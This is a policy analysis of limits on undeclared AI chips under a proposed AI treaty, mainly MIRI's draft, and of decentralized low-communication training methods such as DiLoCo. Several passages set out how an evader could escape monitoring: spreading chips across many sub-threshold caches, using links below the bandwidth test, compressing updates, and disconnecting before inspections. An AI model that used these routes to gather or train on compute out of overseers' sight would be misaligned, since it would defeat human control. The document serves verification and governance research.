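# Undeclared AI Chips: Limits per Site and Limits on a Country's Total

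## What is counted, and the two ways to set a limit

Governments could restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through a treaty that keeps track of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted designs for one, and any design has to settle how many chips may stay undeclared. A limit of zero is unrealistic because university laboratories own a few AI chips, hobbyists own gaming cards that do the same arithmetic more slowly, and chips everywhere break, change hands or sit in warehouses. The limit can apply to each site, to a country's total or to both. The choice matters because many small sites can add up to a large total.

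### What an AI chip is, and why a treaty would count it

Training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and AI chips do many of these operations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium series as prominent examples in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. Leading chips can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

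*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft counts hardware, although its concern is what models can do, because nobody can predict a new model's capabilities with confidence before training it. As a stand-in, it uses the amount of arithmetic done in training, which inspectors can define and measure. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

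A training run is hard to detect from outside the data centre. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive and specialised, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A government that knows where the chips are and what they are used for has a fair idea of who could be training what.

It will want to know this about its rivals before it accepts limits on itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the checking into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm first that declared chips are doing what their owners report, and second that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Limits on undeclared chips belong to the second job and set how much hidden or scattered hardware the parties will accept.

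### A common unit, and why no count is exact

Because AI chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents rather than individually. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running database of the world's supply, counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

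The conversion depends on the number format used to measure a chip's speed. Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which the H100 runs twice as fast. The two methods agree for most chips, but a chip that runs no faster on 8-bit numbers counts for half as much under Epoch AI's method, so a treaty has to specify the format. Neither method measures memory, which also affects how useful a chip is for training.

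Inspectors can count the chips inside a declared data centre almost exactly. They can check every chip's unique identifier against a register. They can also compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls power accounting. A surplus suggests that the building holds unregistered chips.

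Analysts mostly estimate the total number of chips in a country or the world from financial figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) takes Nvidia's reported revenue, splits it among chip models and divides by estimated prices. This method gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025. That was about 15% below the 3 million given by Nvidia's chief executive, even though Nvidia has the best disclosures in the industry. When the same team revised its assumptions about which TPU models Google had been buying, its estimate of the computing capacity of all TPUs rose by 36%, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. For Huawei's output in 2025, the team had to choose between outside figures ranging from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

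Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The database also makes no explicit allowance for retired chips, and it includes delivered chips that are not yet installed. A treaty that opened manufacturers' sales records would remove much of this guesswork, but it would help less in counting chips that failed and were scrapped, or that crossed a border under false papers.

### Exempt chips and unaccounted chips

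A chip can be absent from a country's declarations for a lawful reason or a suspicious one. Exempt chips are those that nobody had to declare, because they fall below a size limit or belong to an excluded class such as consumer GPUs. Unaccounted chips are those that the country should have declared, according to production and trade records, but did not. An example is the chips in a thousand servers that customs officers logged on arrival but that appear in no register.

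Exempt chips and unaccounted-for chips are hard to tell apart on paper. Suppose that records show 1,000,000 H100-equivalents entering a country, net of exports and scrap, and that the government has declared 950,000. The other 50,000 could all be exempt and spread over thousands of small owners, or they could all be in one secret facility. Part of the gap could also be an error in the records. Subtraction gives only the combined total, so an investigator needs a separate estimate of the exempt chips to work out how many are unaccounted for.

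Gaps of this kind already exist, although no treaty yet requires anyone to declare their chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China in breach of American export controls, but the allegation is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Government records also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with smuggling.

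The categories can also overlap. Many sellers on China's grey market dealt in dozens of chips at a time. Under a treaty that exempted small holdings, a buyer with ten smuggled chips would not have to declare them, even if another country's trade records listed them as missing. The drafters would have to decide which category applies.

### A limit for each site, or a limit for the country

A site threshold is the computing capacity above which the owner must declare the chips at one place or in one cluster. A national tolerance is the largest total of undeclared chips in one country that an agreement accepts. The other parties treat a larger total as a possible breach, which gives them reason to ask questions but does not prove that a breach occurred.

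A limit per site and a limit on a country's total have different effects when undeclared chips are spread across many small stores, or caches. Scher and colleagues set the site threshold in their draft at 16 H100-equivalents, so an owner must declare only a cluster larger than that. A country with 1,000 caches of exactly 16 would hold 16,000 undeclared H100-equivalents without breaking the rule, because the rule limits the size of each cache and not the number of caches. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so all 1,000 caches would cost roughly $500 million. A state or a large company could easily afford that, but a hobbyist could not. Cutting the threshold to 8 would not help much by itself, since the same owner could spread the chips over twice as many sites.

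The MIRI draft has a safeguard against this. It counts chips that are networked to work together as one cluster wherever they are, so if the 1,000 caches jointly trained a model, they would become a single undeclared cluster of 16,000 chips. But the safeguard depends on how the chips are used. An inspector who finds 16 chips in one cache has not found a violation, and would still have to prove that the cache is connected to the other 999.

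A national tolerance of, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents would flag this country whatever its caches were used for, since its total is 6,000 too high. But the same tolerance could miss a hidden hall with 500 H100-equivalents, which is about thirty times a site threshold of 16 but would not by itself exceed the national tolerance. The site threshold binds whoever runs the site, while the tolerance binds the government, which may have to explain a total made up entirely of chips whose owners obeyed the law.

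Scher and colleagues write that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share of the world's stock, so they argue that a treaty must track down old chips as well as new ones. The same point equally supports capping the sum of small holdings, but their draft's article on undeclared chips sets no such cap. How much that omission matters depends on whether small clusters can be useful together. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models that developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. If developers could train a dangerous model across clusters that are each permitted, a site rule would need to be supplemented with further monitoring or restrictions.

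### From chips to training compute

To judge whether a given number of undeclared chips is worth worrying about, one has to turn it into an amount of training. The conversion is a product of five factors:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time × efficiency

The number of chips is in H100-equivalents. Operations per second is the peak speed of one H100, 990 trillion in the 16-bit format. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Scher and colleagues use 50% and describe their settings as realistic but optimistic. Time is the length of the run in seconds. Efficiency accounts for a separate loss that occurs when an operator spreads chips over many sites, where some of the arithmetic they complete contributes less to the model than it would in one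 hall. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, expresses that loss as a ratio between 0 and 1. For a single site the ratio is 1.

Take 1,000 H100-equivalents running at one site for a year, which is about 31.5 million seconds:

1,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × (31.5 × 10⁶) × 1 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about sixteen times the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training, and about five times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. In the 8-bit format the speed doubles and the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, consistent with Scher and colleagues' figure of 11.7 days for such a cluster to reach 10²⁴. The largest training run Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times the 16-bit total.

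Half as many chips running for twice as long do the same amount of training. A limit on chips therefore always depends on an assumption about how long a hidden project could run before someone noticed it.

The formula also works in reverse. Once negotiators have chosen a dangerous amount of training and a period of time, it gives the number of chips needed to do that much training in that time. This number is similar to the "significant quantity" used by nuclear inspectors, which is roughly the material for one bomb. For 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at one site, on the 16-bit settings above, it is 64 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after one year 21 chips would be enough to reach the capability that had required 64, which is partly why their draft restricts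 research on algorithms as well as hardware.

### The two errors a limit can make

A limit that is too loose lets a dangerous total go unnoticed. Nuclear safeguards have failed in this way. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that early inspections concentrated on the facilities states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspectors.

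A national tolerance that is too tight leads to accusations over harmless gaps, such as those caused by unrecorded scrap, late paperwork or a wrong guess about prices. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that suspicion of secret projects could cause the arrangement to collapse. False alarms would add to that suspicion. A site threshold that is too low covers hobbyists and small laboratories, and each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

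With a site threshold, drafters can trade one error against the other using counts they trust. A national tolerance is harder to set, because the amount of hardware that matters is far smaller than the uncertainty about the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, which is 3,000 times the size of the cluster in the worked example. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the estimate includes chips abroad that Chinese firms rent and was made without declarations or inspections. But even if a treaty cut the error to 1%, the remaining uncertainty would be 28,000 H100-equivalents, more than the combined contents of all 1,000 caches.

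As the stock of AI chips grows, a constant percentage error covers more chips every year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A government that believes one hidden project could be catastrophic will want a low tolerance and will accept frequent false alarms. A government that expects to be inspected has reason to ask for a higher tolerance.

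## How a site rule decides what counts as one cluster

A site threshold of 16 H100-equivalents can be applied only if the rule also states which chips to add together. Suppose a university keeps 12 H100s in its physics building and another 10 in a laboratory across the road. It must declare all 22 if the two rooms count as one cluster, and none if they count as separate clusters. A rule could group chips because they stand on one site, are linked by fast cables, work on the same task or have the same owner. It must also state whether to add up the chips' speed, their memory or both.

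### Three written definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a reportable cluster. According to the Federal Register (2023), the machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second), and together capable of a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Two machines also counted as connected if each had a link to a third. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit format or 50,000 in the 8-bit format, and the order did not specify a format. These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

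The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) kept the figure of 10²⁰ but raised the link speed to over 300 Gbit/s, without explaining the change. It also dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Companies would have had to state speeds without "sparsity", a chip feature that skips zeros and allows manufacturers to advertise higher figures. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

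The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 requires every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, to be declared and monitored. Chips count as one cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between the machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed US rule (2024) | MIRI draft (November 2025) |
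|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single data centre | No condition | Co-located |
| Links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total |
| Joint work | No condition | No condition | Networked to work together |
| Size | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second |
| How the tests combine | Links and location must both hold | Links must hold | Any one of the three joins the chips |

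The American size limit is about 6,300 times higher than the one in MIRI's treaty because the US government wanted reports from only a few very large companies, while the treaty is meant to leave nobody with enough unmonitored hardware for a prohibited training run.

The last row of the table matters as much as the numbers. Under the executive order, a company could avoid reporting by failing any one condition, for example by dividing its machines between two data centres. The MIRI draft counts a large group of chips as one cluster if it meets any one of the joining tests.

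### Chips in the same place

Location is the easiest test to check. An inspector can walk through a building and count the chips in it, whatever the owner claims about their use. The test also covers chips that are switched off or still in boxes, which matters because the owner could use them later.

The executive order did not define a "datacenter", and the MIRI draft does not define "co-located". A large company may put five halls on one campus, each with its own power supply, and neither text settles whether they count as one place or five. Scher and colleagues give an example of a covered cluster, which is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. They do not require the servers to have a common owner or to be connected by cable. Three small firms that each rent space for one such server in the same commercial data centre would form a cluster of 24 H100s. The firms might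 not know about each other, so the duty to notice the total would have to fall on the landlord or the government.

Drafters can also define a site by its electricity use. An American order of July 2025 on building data centres (Federal Register, 2025) covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the order applies at around 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size in Executive Order 14110. A power limit avoids the need to count chips, but it allows more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. It is also of little use for small sites, since at the same ratio 16 H100-equivalents draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

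The main weakness of a location test is that it can miss a cluster whose data centres are far apart. Rahman cites a 2025 study of a design that would use 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to join 23 large data centres into one supercomputer drawing 10 gigawatts. Under the executive order, the government would have assessed each of the 23 separately, and any that fell below 10²⁰ operations per second would have gone unreported.

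### Fast links between machines

A test based on link speed can count the buildings on a campus, or data centres in different cities, as one cluster if their owner has connected them with fast cable. The test uses link speed because chips in ordinary training constantly exchange results and sit idle if the results arrive late. Modern data centres use connections of 400 Gbit/s or more for this reason. An inspector can check the rating of the network equipment, but the rating is the link's maximum capacity rather than its actual traffic.

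The proposed American rule would probably have covered some data centres in different cities, since it no longer required a single site. But the regulation itself referred to "data center networking", which might exclude a long-distance cable, while the department's explanation referred only to "networking".

MIRI chose a much lower speed for its own draft, 25 Gbit/s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a MIRI blog post on a later amendment, explains that this is slower than the connections inside AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. It is about 80 times the average American download speed of 310 Mbit/s (million bits per second), so a household is unlikely to meet the test by accident.

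MIRI's bandwidth limit was also meant to be low enough to prevent useful training below it, but it is not. Low-communication training, in which separated groups of chips exchange updates only rarely, needs far less bandwidth. Rahman calculates that sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents could together do more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training with under 40 Mbit/s of traffic at each, less than one six-hundredth of MIRI's limit. Lowering the limit to match would cover a large share of household connections, so the test would no longer distinguish a training network from two homes with broadband.

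Another problem is that the MIRI draft measures speed by adding up the bandwidth between all the machines in a group. Read literally, this rule would count 1,000 sites with 40 Mbit/s each as one cluster, because their total of 40 Gbit/s exceeds the 25 Gbit/s threshold. It would also count 1,000 unrelated computers with the same connection speed. MIRI's explanation compares 25 Gbit/s with the speed of a single connection, which suggests that MIRI did not intend the literal reading. A treaty would have to settle the point, because the two readings give different results for networks with many sites and slow links.

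### A common task or a common owner

The clause on joint work in the MIRI draft covers distant sites with slow connections, which the other tests miss. It is also very broad, since it refers to "workloads" of any kind. If three universities connected eight H100s each to simulate the climate, they would have a covered cluster of 24 chips for as long as the project lasted.

But the clause does not apply to chips that are merely available for joint work. Someone who puts 16 chips in each of 1,000 rented rooms and leaves them idle has not networked them to do anything. The draft's separate provisions against splitting up clusters may still apply.

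An ownership test would catch this person on the first day, without any evidence about cables or software, but none of the three definitions includes one. Under the executive order, whoever possessed a cluster had to report it, but separate holdings did not count as one cluster just because the same company possessed them. A company could have owned ten data centres, each slightly below 10²⁰ operations per second, and reported none of them.

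Counting chips by owner would put a large university over a limit of 16 if it had 40 H100s spread over a dozen departments that never work together. Someone hiding a project could stay under the limit by buying through shell companies or persuading associates to buy chips in their own names. The company that owns a rented chip may also not know what its customer is doing with it.

The records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. A treaty could improve the records by requiring sellers to register buyers, but someone would still have to find out who controls each buyer.

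### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues began with the amounts of training that their draft regulates, and worked out how long a small cluster would need to reach them. At the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s perform

16 × (1,980 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the approval requirement begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. So the owner of an exempt cluster could easily do a training run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would be slow.

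Another reason for the threshold is that very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old games consoles. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They say clusters of 16 are already likely to be challenging to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

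The threshold is therefore a compromise, and the draft allows it to be changed. The treaty's technical body could lower it to 8, for example. The body's director could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

One objection is that a limit of 16 chips is far too low. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to match one, and runs of this size have not caused a catastrophe. If a treaty's goal is to keep small owners about 50 years away from such a run, and better algorithms cut the compute required tenfold, the limit could be 64 chips.

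The drafters reply that their ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower than the figure in the objection, and that this explains most of the disagreement. They also prefer to use the 8-bit speed, which halves all the times. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so it would be a serious gap under their ceiling.

Whether a limit of 16 chips is too low depends on whether the training ceiling of 10²⁴ is too low. MIRI defends the ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligent system, and that the best existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. A treaty would also take a year or two to enter into force, and by then the same amount of training would produce a more capable model. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that the ceiling should be 10²⁴ rather than, say, 10²⁵. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would allow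 160 chips, assuming the same two years of training.

The objection is itself weak in assuming that better algorithms would take 50 years to deliver a tenfold gain. At the historical rate of a threefold improvement each year, that gain takes about two years. The draft treaty would restrict research to slow this down, but Rahman, after consulting its authors, assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take less than six years.

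The two-year figure also assumes that the 16 chips work alone. Four such clusters working together would take six months if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The reasoning for 16 therefore depends on how well the rule's tests identify clusters that should count as one.

### The memory limit of April 2026

On 9 April 2026, MIRI changed its definition so that a cluster also counts if its accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the AI chips, exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes (GB). Memory is a second measure of a cluster's size, applied after other tests, such as whether chips share a building or are connected by a cable, have determined which chips belong to the cluster.

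A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train by itself. During training, the chips must store the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and several other values for each parameter. In Rahman's simulated sites, this takes roughly 14 to 16 GB per billion parameters. If a model does not fit, the operator must waste computation, either by training a smaller model or by splitting a single copy across several sites that send each other intermediate results over the internet.

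A limit on speed alone left a way around this problem, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The older Nvidia A100 is less than a third as fast as the H100 but has the same 80 GB of memory. Fifty A100s count as 15.76 H100-equivalents, so they were exempt, although they hold 4,000 GB, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. At Rahman's prices, they also cost $50,000 less than the 16 H100s ($350,000 compared with $400,000).

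The table shows how many chips of each type an exempt site could hold before and after the change. The first two columns of figures come from Rahman's list of site designs. The last column is 1,280 GB divided by the chip's memory, where that is the tighter limit.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Memory of those chips (GB) | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 |
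| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 | 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 | 17 |

The effect is large for A100s and Huawei's chips. An exempt site with A100s shrinks from almost 16 H100-equivalents to about 5. The TPU v6e, which has little memory, is unaffected.

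Rahman estimates that the memory limit reduces the largest model an exempt site can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Someone evading the treaty would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality. MIRI's post estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a model close to the state of the art, while Rahman's paper, published a month later, estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a doubling would not stop a government. The larger number of sites is probably the more useful effect, because each one needs equipment, a building and people who might talk. Rahman rates the measure as moderately effective against both states and private groups.

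*The Closing Window* likewise says a memory limit might be enough, and suggests reducing the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if it is not.

Rahman expects the memory limit to place little burden on ordinary users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers fall below it. Eight-chip H100 servers do, with 640 GB, but next-generation servers may not. By Rahman's figures for Nvidia's GB200 system, eight of its chips have 1,536 GB and count as about 18 H100-equivalents, which puts them over both limits. A laboratory that replaces one old server with a new one of this kind could therefore have a covered cluster.

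The amended text also has two drafting problems. First, the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory on graphics cards, and 54 cards with 24 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB. MIRI's post instead describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the more expensive type found in data-centre chips, and Rahman assumes for that reason that studios which render films on graphics cards would be exempt. Second, the article that requires governments to declare their clusters still describes exempt chips by computing capacity alone, so a site with 50 A100s is covered by one article and apparently exempt under another.

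### A use that the hardware does not show

The memory limit makes each exempt site less useful, but it does not help an inspector decide whether two exempt sites count as one cluster. For sites with slow connections, the answer still depends on the clause about joint work. As MIRI points out, someone caught with one small cluster could deny doing anything prohibited.

An inspector who visits a site can count the chips, look up their speed and memory, and check the ratings of the network equipment. But whether the chips are "networked to perform workloads together" depends on what software is running and which other machines it exchanges data with. Two rooms could contain identical equipment, with 16 H100s each and the same internet connection. A small company might be using the first to test drug molecules, while the chips in the second are training part of a model that 999 other sites are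 also training. The second operator can disconnect from the network when the inspector arrives.

A cluster defined by use can also appear and disappear quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires governments to update their registers of clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Those periods suit equipment that has to be physically moved, but software can connect a thousand sites within minutes and disconnect them before the next update is due. The draft does not specify whether the sites still count as a covered cluster once disconnected.

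Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, including every combination of chips above the threshold. On this view, 1,000 caches of 16 chips are a problem because someone could combine them, and an inspector need not prove that anyone has. But every owner of a few AI chips then counts towards the total, including the laboratories and hobbyists that the threshold of 16 was meant to exempt.

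## How one model can be trained across many small sites

A thousand exempt clusters can substitute for a large training cluster only if they can train one model together. Ordinary training methods don't allow this because they need links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Since 2023, researchers have cut the traffic between sites enough that a loose network of participants has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. That run used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known runs, but about half the amount that the MIRI draft would prohibit.

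### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each step of training a language model, the chips process a batch of text and compute how much to raise or lower each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. The list of these proposed changes is the gradient. The chips then adjust all the parameters slightly. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

In data parallelism, a developer uses many chips at once by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups average their gradients and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. At every step, the groups must exchange gradients containing one number for every parameter, and none can begin the next step until the average arrives.

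Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over household internet connections. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical household upload speed, one exchange between sites with 32 bits per number would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last roughly 5,000 years. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates by simulation that ordinary training of a model this size needs 324 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips busy half the time.

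### DiLoCo, step by step

The method behind most low-communication training is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies of the model drift apart for a while and then reconciled them. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps (500 in the main experiment) and sends nothing to the others.
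3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with. The result has one number per parameter and records the net movement over all 500 steps.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. It has momentum, so a movement that recurs round after round gets a larger push.
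6. Every site receives the new shared model, and the next round begins.

With *k* sites, the shared parameters θ and each site's parameters θᵢ, steps 3 to 5 are:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites finish the round with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86. The parameter fell by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, an average of 0.10, so plain averaging would set it to 0.90. DiLoCo's outer update also uses momentum, which carries over movement from earlier rounds, so it usually gives a somewhat different value. In the experiments, plain averaging performed poorly, and adding momentum improved the results.

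The main test trained a model of 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, across eight sites. The sites communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training with the same amount of compute, yet the resulting model was slightly better. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

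### What the later versions changed

In the original method, each site sends its whole update at once and then waits for the result. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues had the sites send one slice of the model at a time, keep training while it is in transit, and round each number to 4 bits instead of 32. For a model of one billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), traffic fell from 441 terabytes to 1.1, and the model was just as good. Over a link of 1 Gbit/s, the estimated training time fell from 109 hours to less than one.

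Streaming DiLoCo still kept all sites in step, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later with the current model. In one run that mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, the slowest sites were 18% slower than the fastest, but the model did about as well as one trained with a version that waited for every site. With eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched those trained the ordinary way.

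A blog post on *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below the 25 Gbit/s at which the MIRI draft treats machines as one cluster, but still at least 30 times faster than a typical household upload. Google also owned everything involved, so the run shows what one organisation can do with ordinary connections between data centres, but is weaker evidence about small sites on home broadband.

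*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper, drops the requirement that all sites agree exactly after each exchange, which makes training less sensitive to delays. Its tests cover models of up to about a billion parameters.

The largest reduction in traffic comes from compressing the updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

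### The traffic for a model of 72 billion parameters

The table applies these methods to a model the size of Covenant-72B, which synchronised every 30 steps. It shows how much data one site must send during those 30 steps and how long sending it would take at 60 Mbit/s. The times exclude receiving data.

| Method | Exchanges in 30 steps | Data per exchange | Total data | Time to send at 60 Mbit/s |
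|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 32 bits | 30 | 288 GB | 8,640 GB | 13 days |
| DiLoCo, 32 bits | 1 | 288 GB | 288 GB | 11 hours |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 1 | 36 GB | 36 GB | 80 minutes |
| DiLoCo with Covenant-72B's compression | 1 | 2 GB | 2 GB | 4 minutes |

The last method sends about 4,400 times less data than the first. In the real run, each site took 20 minutes to complete thirty steps, so a 4-minute delay would be tolerable, but a 13-day delay would make the project pointless.

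Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds per round, which left the chips working 94.5% of the time. They give the speed limits as 110 Mbit/s for sending and 500 Mbit/s for receiving. These figures are inconsistent, because each site had to download the updates of up to 19 others, about 37 GB in all, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, so the participants may have had connections eight times faster than the paper states. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy more than half the time.

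### Runs that groups have completed over the internet

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, was the first model of 10 billion parameters trained in this way. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 independent providers on three continents contributed, with up to 14 servers of eight H100s running at once. The servers worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for one to seven minutes. Each server had half the capacity of MIRI's site threshold, but the draft's clause on joint work would have counted them as a single cluster of up to 112 chips.

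Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when its developers reported it in March 2026. Anybody with suitable hardware could join without approval. An automatic check scored the updates, partly by testing whether they improved the model, and chose up to 20 for each round, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s, so a single participant would probably have been just over the site threshold.

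The table compares these runs with a third internet run, Consilience, and with two models of similar size, each trained in a single data centre. The training compute figures are estimates based on a standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. All the scores come from tests by Lidin and colleagues.

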